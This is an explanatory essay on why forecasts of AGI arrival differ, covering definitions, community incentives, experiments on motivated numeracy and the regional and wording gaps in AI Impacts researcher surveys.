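# How community, career and reputation shape beliefs about when AGI will arrive

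## What AGI dates are, and how group membership could shape them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do roughly all the cognitive work humans do. A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. People use timelines to choose careers, research topics, investments and policies, and their timelines differ by decades. People with short timelines think AGI is more likely than not to arrive within about ten years, while those with long timelines expect it to take several decades.

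Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said AI research was slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, with a steep acceleration probably to follow. On the website Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction, the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032 as of August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from an expert panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures.

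People often explain such gaps by the forecasters' professions, employers or circles of friends. That explanation could be true in several different ways, but some of the gap exists because the three dates answer different questions.

### What a timeline states

A careful timeline spreads probability over many years, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026). His example is Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of early dates. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time implied a 28% chance that transformative AI (Ord's preferred milestone, AI that changes civilisation dramatically) would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one following, and 24% after January 2037.

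Most people quote a single year from their forecast, usually the median or the mode, rather than the whole spread. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, and the mode is the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 9% to 2029, 7% to 2030, 5% to 2031, 4% to 2032 and spreads the rest over the following century. Her modal year is 2027 and her median falls in 2032, though both describe the same forecast. AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because companies probably cannot keep expanding their computing power at the present rate much past 2030, so if AGI has not come by then, the chance per year starts to fall (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*).

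Confusing the modal year with the median has led to inaccurate news reports. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, 2027 was their modal year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The Guardian and other papers later compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians, and so overstated the change. The AI Futures Project objected to this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

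Looser claims include no probability. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). "Could" fits a 5% chance and a 60% chance equally well, so such statements are hard to score even when they sound firm. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research had to spell out what the AI company Anthropic's prediction meant before anyone could prove it wrong, and then gave it a chance of about 6%.

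Headlines leave out the conditions attached to AGI dates. The panel's 50% date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly those numbers would reach an overall 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which happens between 2050 and the panel's 75% date of 2065. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

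### How definitions move dates

The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. Falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date. The headline milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is narrower. It is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project has a separate, later milestone for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and only the date for that milestone is comparable with the panel's 2050.

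Other definitions have different requirements. The Metaculus question includes a robotics requirement, so a system that did every desk job perfectly would still not meet it. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

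The clearest evidence of how much wording alone can change forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for the automation of all occupations was 2116. Both dates came from one pool of researchers, so professional membership cannot explain the 69-year gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute it to economic deployment, which they take the occupations question to require. Their report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. Their explanation is doubtful, since the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, and an occupation is more or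 less a bundle of tasks. They add that changes of framing within a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

A single precise definition of AGI is not necessarily the answer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below even though none of them could name the step at which they entered it. When a commenter asked him for something measurable, he replied that a sharp criterion, such as AI able to do 99% of today's remote jobs, makes forecasters agonise over the last 1%, which may not matter. The drawback of his approach is that two people with vague definitions may never learn whether they disagree.

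### Five communities and what they have at stake

AI safety researchers and AI company staff attract most of the suspicion that self-interest shapes AGI forecasts. Safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Their field is more urgent if AGI is near, and that urgency brings grants, recruits and influence. Company staff build the systems, and forecasts of early AGI help their employers raise money and increase the value of the staff's own shares.

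The other communities have a stake in AGI dates too. Academic machine-learning researchers mostly publish outside the big companies, and if industry reaches AGI by scaling up current methods, many of them will have spent their careers on ideas that turned out not to matter. Economists have watched growth rates in rich countries stay fairly steady for a long time, and their profession does not reward members who predict a break from that trend. Generalist forecasters make predictions on any subject, and researchers call the best of them superforecasters because they have a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. They earned that record largely on questions where it was usually right to predict little change, and they have a lot to lose by risking their reputation for sobriety on AGI.

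Some people's dates differ from those typical of their group. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo talked with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize and now works at Google DeepMind, and whose median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who forecasts at a nonprofit, has the earlier date. If pay determined their dates, we would expect the reverse, though this is only one pair.

### Four ways that membership and dates can go together

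The usual accusation is that a group distorts its members' beliefs. Motivated reasoning is judging evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In identity-protective cognition, the person wants to keep their standing in a group that holds a certain belief. Reputational lock-in is a related pressure, a reluctance to revise a date after publicly staking one's credibility on it. Deference can have the same effect without any such motive, when a person adopts a trusted colleague's estimate and never works it out for herself. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gives a candid example of group influence in the AI Futures Project's record of its past forecasts. His median went from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he recalls that this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. He does not say whether their arguments or just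 their company influenced him, and he may not know.

Selection produces the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. People who already expect AGI soon take jobs in AI safety or at AI companies, and people who think it is a century away work on other things. A survey of either workplace would then find early dates that the workplace didn't cause. Lifland used to reason this way. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought they were "biased toward / selected for short timelines".

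Members may also engage in strategic reporting, which means giving a date that differs from their real estimate, or choosing which figure to stress, because of the effect on their audience. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide, but he has not said that he changed his date for that purpose. Strategic reporting can also have a conscientious motive. One commenter on Ord's essay explains that he states probabilities closer to his private view than to the view he holds after taking other experts into account, because if everyone published blended figures, people would end up deferring to estimates that were themselves based on deference. He thinks the difference is small.

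Members of different groups may instead know or assume different things. Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo mostly to one hypothesis, the software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research so much, with a fixed stock of computing power and data, that the improvement feeds on itself through many rounds. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Lifland and Erdil disagree about something else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can agree on how fast benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI) will rise and still expect AGI at very different times, if one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide to real work. Hastings-Woodhouse collects the usual reasons for thinking so: benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, most jobs include few such tasks, and some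 of the largest past advances in algorithms needed more hardware as well as cleverness. A person could hold any of these views without having a stake in the outcome.

### Four tests

The four explanations predict different things, so a case can sometimes tell them apart.

One test of group influence is whether membership still predicts a person's AGI date once knowledge and question wording are held fixed. If the gap between two groups closes when their members read the same material and answer the same question, information explains it. If the gap remains, it has some other cause, though not necessarily loyalty. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This counts equally against the idea that better information would produce agreement and the idea that colleagues come to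 think alike. The test is hard to apply because groups largely decide what their members read, which makes knowledge hard to hold fixed.

A person's AGI date cannot have come from their salary if they held it before taking the job. Kokotajlo, for example, has written that his median AGI date was already 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022. Friends and earlier colleagues could still have influenced him, since he had followed the field from about 2013.

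If people report AGI dates strategically, they would give one date to investors or ministers and another to colleagues. The AI Futures Project reports that some company researchers it respects have repeated their early predictions in private as well as in public. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because the project's members also expect AGI early, they decided which researchers counted as respected, and nobody else can check the conversations.

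One test of forecasters is whether they revise their dates in both directions as evidence arrives. A consistent forecaster's probability that AGI will come by, say, 2035 must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she could foresee that next year's figure would be higher, she should raise it today. Over many revisions, then, her date should move earlier at some times and later at others, in a pattern she could not have predicted, and a date that only ever moves one way invites suspicion. But a long run of real surprises, such as AI researchers had in the years around ChatGPT's release, will also push everyone one way for a while. Medians also drift later if nothing happens, because each year that passes without AGI rules out the probability assigned to that year. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later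 during 2025 and earlier in the spring of 2026, so they pass at least a crude version of the test.

### Why a motive does not refute a belief

Even if a case fails every test and a group turns out to believe in an early date because the belief benefits its members, the date could still be right. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 depends on chips, algorithms and money, not on the psychology of the people forecasting it. A motive is a reason to give less weight to someone's unsupported claims, but not to an argument that others can check. All five communities have motives, so anyone who treated a motive as a refutation would have to reject the late dates as well as the early ones.

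Correcting forecasts only for obvious interests can mislead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with about eighteen months of results. Company leaders, who had the clearest financial reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic. By his estimate, things they expected in six months took six to eighteen. AI experts underestimated the pace of progress. So did superforecasters, who had no product to sell and were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two had passed that by July. The comparison covers benchmarks, revenue and similar near-term measures, so it does not settle when AGI will arrive. Todd is not neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics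 accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow, and readers can check his figures.

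## Experiments on identity and reasoning

The claim that a community influences when its members expect AGI draws on identity-protective cognition, an idea psychologists have tested mostly on American party politics. The idea became well known largely because of one experiment, in which people read a small table of numbers about gun control. Researchers who repeated the experiment found that political identity affected how people read the table, but they mostly did not find the more surprising result, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased.

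### The skin cream and the gun ban

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) studied why Americans still disagree about factual questions, such as whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduces crime, when evidence is easy to find. Dan Kahan, of Yale Law School, and his co-authors compared two explanations. The first is that most people are bad at interpreting evidence, in which case people who are good at it should disagree less. The second is that people have a reason to read the evidence as their group does. An ordinary citizen's opinion about guns has no effect on the crime rate, but holding the wrong one can lose him his friends' trust and sometimes economic opportunities. Someone skilled with numbers can fit the evidence to the group's view better than someone who isn't.

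The researchers gave 1,111 US adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them, and then a puzzle. Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Others read about cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. Everyone saw the results in a table with two rows and two columns and had to state which result the table supported. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a later paper on the same kind of puzzle, has a gun-control example with these figures (the last column is added here):

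| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Kahan and colleagues showed participants a table in which crime rose in a smaller share of cities with gun control than of cities without it. The table had more than twice as many cities with gun control as without. Most people look first at the 223 cities with gun control where crime rose. That number is larger than both the 75 cities with gun control where crime fell and the 107 without it where crime rose, so gun control seems to have made crime worse. The researchers chose the numbers so that both of these comparisons led to the wrong answer. For some participants they swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer without changing any numbers.

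The puzzle stumped 59% of participants. In the skin-cream version, skill with numbers helped a great deal. About 75% of the top tenth on the numeracy test found the right answer, and Democrats and Republicans did equally well. In the gun version, only 57% of the top tenth did, and partisans were more likely to be right when the answer fitted their views than when it clashed with them. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated this gap at 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

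The researchers attributed the wider gap to skilled people checking the numbers mainly when their first impression is unwelcome. A highly numerate conservative who sees at a glance that the ban seems to have raised crime accepts that and stops. If the first glance suggests that the ban worked, she checks the sums and finds the mistake. The results fit this explanation. When the right answer suited their politics, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate ones, and highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely. When the right answer was unwelcome, the advantage shrank to 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, both within the margin of error.

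The claim that skill makes bias worse rests on the 20-point difference between the 45-point gap and the 25-point gap. The margin of error on that difference is 16 points, so the true figure could be as small as 4 or as large as 36. People now cite the finding as a general truth about clever people despite this wide range.

### What the replications found

Researchers soon disagreed about whether the effect replicated. Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias, reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce it. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters suggested that failures to replicate might come from small convenience samples, which don't represent ordinary Americans.

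Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer that objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original study, from a panel representative of the US population, and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They also preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting data so that they could not pick whichever analysis gave the best result. Each participant got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

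Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped people about equally whether or not the answer suited them, and the extra bias among more numerate people, which had made the original study famous, was almost exactly zero. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points among participants below the median for numeracy and 2 points among those above it. This is the reverse of the original finding, though it could be chance. Taxation was the only topic on which the results leaned towards the original finding, and that too could be chance.

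The 9.3 points are not directly comparable with the original 25 and 45. Kahan and colleagues estimated the gap between fairly committed partisans on each side, while Stagnaro and colleagues averaged over the whole sample, including people with weak loyalties. So the drop does not show that the influence of identity is a fifth of what people had thought.

Other attempts mostly point in the same direction. Stagnaro and colleagues count six failed replications, three mixed results and one success, in Australia. They class a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues as mixed, whereas *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants leaned towards the conclusions they favoured, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed the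 size of this bias. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no partisan gap among 1,114 people who read similar puzzles about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. This is surprising for such a divisive subject, and it suggests that even the basic identity effect does not appear everywhere.

People sometimes dismiss a clever AGI forecaster on the ground that cleverness only makes her better at defending what her friends believe. The original experiment supported that argument, but the larger replication did not. The replication doesn't suggest that experts are less biased either, because across the five topics the identity gap was about as large among numerate people as among the rest. Nobody knows what a nine-point gap in reading a table, a task that takes a few minutes and has a right answer, would mean for an AGI date that someone reached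 over years of reading and argument. Small biases could accumulate over that time, or colleagues could catch them.

### Three readings of one announcement

Motive and distrust can produce the same behaviour, which is a harder problem than replication. Suppose three people each give AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and then a company announces a breakthrough. How much each should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of such an announcement if AGI is near divided by the chance if it is not. Each person converts her probability into odds (20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

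The first person thinks that companies mostly announce breakthroughs when they have them. She puts the chance of this announcement at 60% if AGI is near and 20% if it isn't, a ratio of 3. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and her probability from 20% to 43%. The second has noticed that this company announces a breakthrough every few months regardless of its progress, so her ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 20%. The third thinks that a company close to AGI would keep quiet to avoid alerting its rivals, while a stalled company would need headlines to raise money. She puts the chance of the announcement at 40% if AGI is near and 50% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.8, and her probability falls to 17%.

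None of them has made a mistake in reasoning, and their disagreement can be explained without a motive. If the company makes a second announcement and they treat it as new evidence of the same strength, they end up at 69%, 20% and 14%. The three began with the same estimate and heard the same news, but they now look like members of opposed camps.

Suppose each of these people has a twin with a motive. The first twin owns shares in the company and wants the news to be true. The third is an academic who has spent twenty years on a rival method. They reach the same ratios as the originals, 3 and 0.8, but because those ratios support the conclusions they want. An observer who sees only the probabilities can't tell the twins from the originals. Kahan's account of motivated reasoning also places the fault in the likelihood ratio. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, a person fits the likelihood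 ratio of new information to her group's outlook, so the arithmetic that follows can still be correct.

The third person may still be showing group influence if she distrusts AI companies because everyone in her department does. But Kahan and colleagues regard relying on one's own circle as normal and usually sensible. Nobody can check most of the science they depend on, so people learn whom to believe, and they are best at judging the knowledge of people who share their outlook. An academic who takes her view of AI companies from trusted colleagues is forming it the way everyone forms their views about medicine.

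*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) examines the two standard experimental designs in this field. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, so that it pleases some participants and annoys others. In the other, they keep the information fixed and switch which party endorses it. Both designs are meant to change only the participants' motive. Tappin and colleagues argue that the designs often change other things too, such as how well the message fits what a person already believes, so a difference in response could come from any of these.

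Suppose a researcher tells half of her participants that a company has made a breakthrough towards AGI and the other half that the same company's progress has stalled. A sceptic can reasonably dismiss the first message and believe the second, because companies have reason to boast and little reason to admit failure. The researcher could mistake this for bias in favour of late dates.

This objection weakens the gun-control experiment less than one might expect, because participants had to state what the table showed, and someone who distrusts a study can still read its numbers. But a person has good reason to recheck a result that conflicts with what she thinks she knows, even if she doesn't care about her standing among her friends. Kahan and colleagues found a hint of this in their data. Whatever their politics, participants were much more likely to solve the puzzle when the right answer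 was that the ban had raised crime. The researchers took this as a sign that many people on both sides expected such bans to fail.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political identity from that of prior belief by controlling for whether the right answer matched what each participant already believed about the topic. A match added about 6 points to the chance of a correct answer, but the effect of political identity fell only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is decent evidence that something besides prior belief influences people's answers, although no short questionnaire captures everything a person believes about gun control.

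### Designs that can separate motive from distrust

Paying participants for correct answers is the simplest improvement. If partisans move closer together when money is at stake, some of the original gap came from lack of effort or a wish to show support for their side. Announcing the payment before participants see the table can change how they read it, while announcing it afterwards can change only what they report. Researchers can't score a 2040 AGI forecast for years, so they would have to pay for correct answers to short-range questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, and hope that the same biases affect those answers.

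Researchers can also randomise the source by showing everyone the same paragraph about an AI advance and crediting it, at random, to an AI company, a university laboratory or a well-known sceptic. If the responses differ, the source caused the difference. But loyalty and distrust would both produce this result, which is Tappin and colleagues' objection again. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* offers one clue about which matters more. In two large experiments on party endorsements, people relied less on the endorsement when they had information about the policy itself, but not when they merely thought harder. So at least some people follow their party because they know little else about the question, and someone who repeats her laboratory's AGI date may do so for the same reason.

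The most useful addition is to measure trust before showing the paragraph, by asking each participant how likely each source would be to publish it if AGI were near, and how likely if it weren't. Those two answers fix the likelihood ratio in advance. The third person in the example answered 40% and 50%, so her stated distrust implies a fall from 20% to 17%. A fall to 10% would imply a ratio of about 0.44, and her stated distrust would explain only part of it. But what she wants to believe might also have shaped her answers about trust. The method can therefore identify people whose reaction is out of line with their stated trust, but it would miss a motivated person whose reaction matches it.

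Researchers could test whether a financial motive changes forecasts by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a small holding of shares in an AI company, showing everyone the same announcement and paying everyone for accuracy. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in everything else, including trust, so if the new shareholders gave earlier dates for AGI, the shares would be the cause. Another approach, suggested on Kahan's website, is to ask questions so new that participants have no opinion to defend. If they still split along group lines, attachment to existing opinions can't be the reason, though differing trust in the source still could be.

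### No such experiment on AGI dates

Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind on AGI forecasts, whether with AI researchers, staff of AI companies, or people whose own jobs AI threatens, such as translators or programmers. This last group would be especially informative because they have reason to hope that AGI is far off, whereas the people usually suspected of bias gain from early dates. The existing evidence includes an account by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, of his own past resistance to worries about AI, and an adversarial collaboration (a joint project between people who disagree) on the risks of AI. Neither had a comparison group randomly assigned a different motive.

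Kahan's table would not be hard to adapt to AI. Programmers and AI company staff could read a table showing whether software teams with and without AI agents finished on time or late, with the headings swapped for half of the readers. A second version would replace the agents with new office chairs. If both groups read the chair table equally well but each misread the AI table when the answer was unwelcome, that would be a first sign of motivated reasoning about AI's usefulness today, though not about the date of AGI.

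Finding enough participants would be harder. A study needs roughly a thousand people to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point gap at the usual significance level. Recruiting that many American voters is easy, but AI safety researchers are a small community and would quickly guess what the study was about.

The theory may also fit some forecasters better than others. Kahan and colleagues stress that facts rarely become signs of group loyalty (Americans don't divide by party over antibiotics), and their argument depends on mistakes having no personal consequences. A commentator who is wrong about AGI by twenty years may never suffer for it. But an investor might lose a fortune, and a student who leaves university because she expects AGI by 2030 has bet several years of her life on that date. Such people have strong reasons to get the answer right, whatever their friends believe.

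## The gap between Asian and North American researchers

The best evidence of group differences in AGI forecasts comes from surveys, since there are no experiments on the subject. The first large survey of machine-learning researchers, in 2016, found that those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 44 years sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Both groups had published at the same conferences and answered the same questions.

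In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Each respondent gave three points on a forecast, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061. Asian respondents' average reached 50% in 30 years, and North Americans' in 74. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

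The survey grouped respondents by where they took their first degree, which Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her co-authors used as a stand-in for country of origin. They pointed out that many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia. Someone with a first degree from Beijing and a job in California counted as Asian. The 44-year gap is therefore between people who took their first degrees in different regions, wherever they went on to work.

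### The 2016 answers in detail

Grace and colleagues used a regression to check whether other differences between the respondents explained the gap. It estimated the effects of region, gender, seniority, citations and the form of the question, each with the others held fixed. After these adjustments, North Americans still put HLMI nearly three times as far off as Asians did, and Europeans put it about 1.7 times as far off. Gender, seniority and citations made no detectable difference.

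The results for seniority and citations count slightly against the idea that academics give late dates to protect their life's work. If that were true, the most senior and most cited researchers should have given the latest dates. But the median respondent had been in the field for only six years and so had little to protect.

Perhaps people educated in Asia were simply more optimistic about technology. The answers about particular jobs don't fit that explanation very well. The survey asked when it would become feasible for machines to do certain jobs better and more cheaply than people, and Grace and colleagues give these medians, in years from 2016, by region of first degree:

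| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian respondents gave an earlier date than North Americans in every row, but the difference ranges from about five months for truck drivers to a factor of two for retail staff. Europeans' expected date for machines replacing AI researchers was 29 years earlier than Asians'. If one general attitude explained all these answers, the differences should be more similar.

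The figures are also rough. Asian respondents predicted that AI research would be automated almost five years after all occupations, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation.

### How the gap changed after 2016

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, with usable forecasts from 296 authors. In a model that contained only personal characteristics, people whose first degree was from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people whose first degree was from North America. When the researchers added features of the survey itself, only the form of the question remained statistically significant.

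The 2019 regional gap may still have been real. If people received the two forms of the question at random, each region would have had about the same mix, and adding the form to the model should have left a real regional difference mostly intact. But with fewer than 300 people, one region can get more of one form by chance, and a difference can lose statistical significance without shrinking much, so the gap could have been large or small.

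Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition of HLMI. Their version required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 definition covered every task. AI Impacts therefore considers much of their data not directly comparable, and repeated the 2016 questions almost unchanged for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

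In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the gap between Asian and North American respondents was 11 years, down from 44. Some of the narrowing is because forecasts got shorter overall. The forecast for all respondents together fell from 45 years to 24, and if the gap had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about 23 years. The actual gap was about half that, so the two groups do seem to have come closer together.

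In 2016, North American respondents' forecast date for AGI was about 2090 and Asian respondents' was about 2046. By 2023 the date for the whole pool was 2047, so the North Americans must have moved most. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and everyone in the field had seen it. The gap narrowed after both groups had this shared information, which is evidence that it came from differences in information rather than loyalty to a group.

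The comparison is loose because each survey reached different people. The only evidence of how the same people's forecasts changed comes from 49 of the 2016 respondents, whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed again in 2019. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but a shift of that size could be chance in so small a group.

AI Impacts asked its questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The date for HLMI had moved to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. That figure pools all regions and reflects what researchers thought before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

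### Wording moves dates further than region does

In all four of its surveys, AI Impacts asked most respondents the HLMI question and some the question about the automation of all occupations. Grace and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar". The table shows results from Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts, Portfolio, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey. Each date is the year by which the pooled forecast reached a 50% probability.

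| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two question wordings was larger than the gap between the regions in both 2016 (77 years against 44) and 2023 (69 against 11). In 2016, Asian respondents who got the occupations question put full automation 104 years away, while North Americans who got the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put that 74 years away. A typical Asian researcher asked about occupations would therefore have sounded more cautious than a typical North American asked about HLMI, even though the Asian group was supposedly the more impatient one.

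The evidence for the wording effect is also better than the evidence for a regional effect. The 2016 survey assigned questions to respondents at random, so the people who got the two wordings were alike on average, and the wording caused the difference in their answers. Researchers can't randomly assign where people grow up, so the regional gap is only a correlation.

Researchers' timelines also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years. A consistent forecaster's answers to both questions would fit the same probability curve. In 2019, people asked for a year gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for a probability, a bigger effect than the 49% associated with a first degree from Asia. In the 2016 regression, asking for a year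 shortened timelines by about 29%.

It is still unclear why the HLMI and occupations questions get such different answers. Portfolio says that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey don't know either, though they suspect that differences in definition and phrasing contribute.

Reports on these surveys usually quote the HLMI date, and readers take it for what AI researchers believe. AI Impacts conceded in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that its headline date "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. A later reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to both questions and got a median of 2073, 26 years later than the date usually quoted. Pooling represents the answers more fairly, but 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that contradict each other, and perhaps few respondents would have agreed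 with it.

### Possible causes of the regional gap

Differences in specialism might explain the regional gap if, for example, researchers educated in Asia worked more on computer vision and those educated in North America more on theory. Grace and colleagues compared their results with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which asked almost the same question about HLMI. Walsh's median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, and the comparable figure for the machine-learning researchers was 2057. These groups differed by at most eight years, so specialism probably doesn't account for the 44-year regional gap. Specialisms within machine learning could still differ by more than this, and the regression didn't include them.

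Language is another possible explanation, since many respondents with Asian first degrees presumably read the questions in their second language. The 2016 definition of HLMI depends heavily on the word "every", and someone who read "every task" as "most tasks" would give a much earlier date. This would explain why the two groups agreed closely about truck drivers, a question that needs no careful reading, but disagreed so much about HLMI. It doesn't explain why they were ten years apart on retail staff. Researchers could test the idea by randomly giving bilingual respondents the survey in English or in translation.

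Culture is usually the first explanation people suggest, and it is the hardest to establish. Someone who grew up in China during its decades of very rapid growth has seen daily life change completely within twenty years, and may find it easier to imagine that happening again than someone from Ohio, who has seen much less change. If this explains the gap, the groups disagree because their experiences differ, and neither needs a motive to skew its forecasts. That difference in experience could make either group's forecasts better or worse.

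The people who answered the surveys may also have been unusual. Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues had anticipated some of this in 2016, when they left the subject of the survey out of the invitation and looked up the backgrounds of a random sample of people who hadn't replied. About 31% of the people who replied had first degrees from Asia, compared with 34% of those who didn't. For North America, the figures were 25% and 22%. Neither region was badly under-represented, but the Asian researchers who replied may still have had different opinions from those who didn't. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again, only 14% of those who answered had first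 degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't.

The mix of respondents also affects the headline date. Suppose Asian respondents say 30 years, North Americans say 74, and a survey averages their answers. With equal numbers of each, the average is 52 years. If three quarters of the respondents are Asian, it is 41, so the field would seem to expect AGI 11 years sooner although nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts averages in a more complicated way, but the mix can affect its results too, and part of the change between any two surveys could come from a change in who publishes at the conferences.

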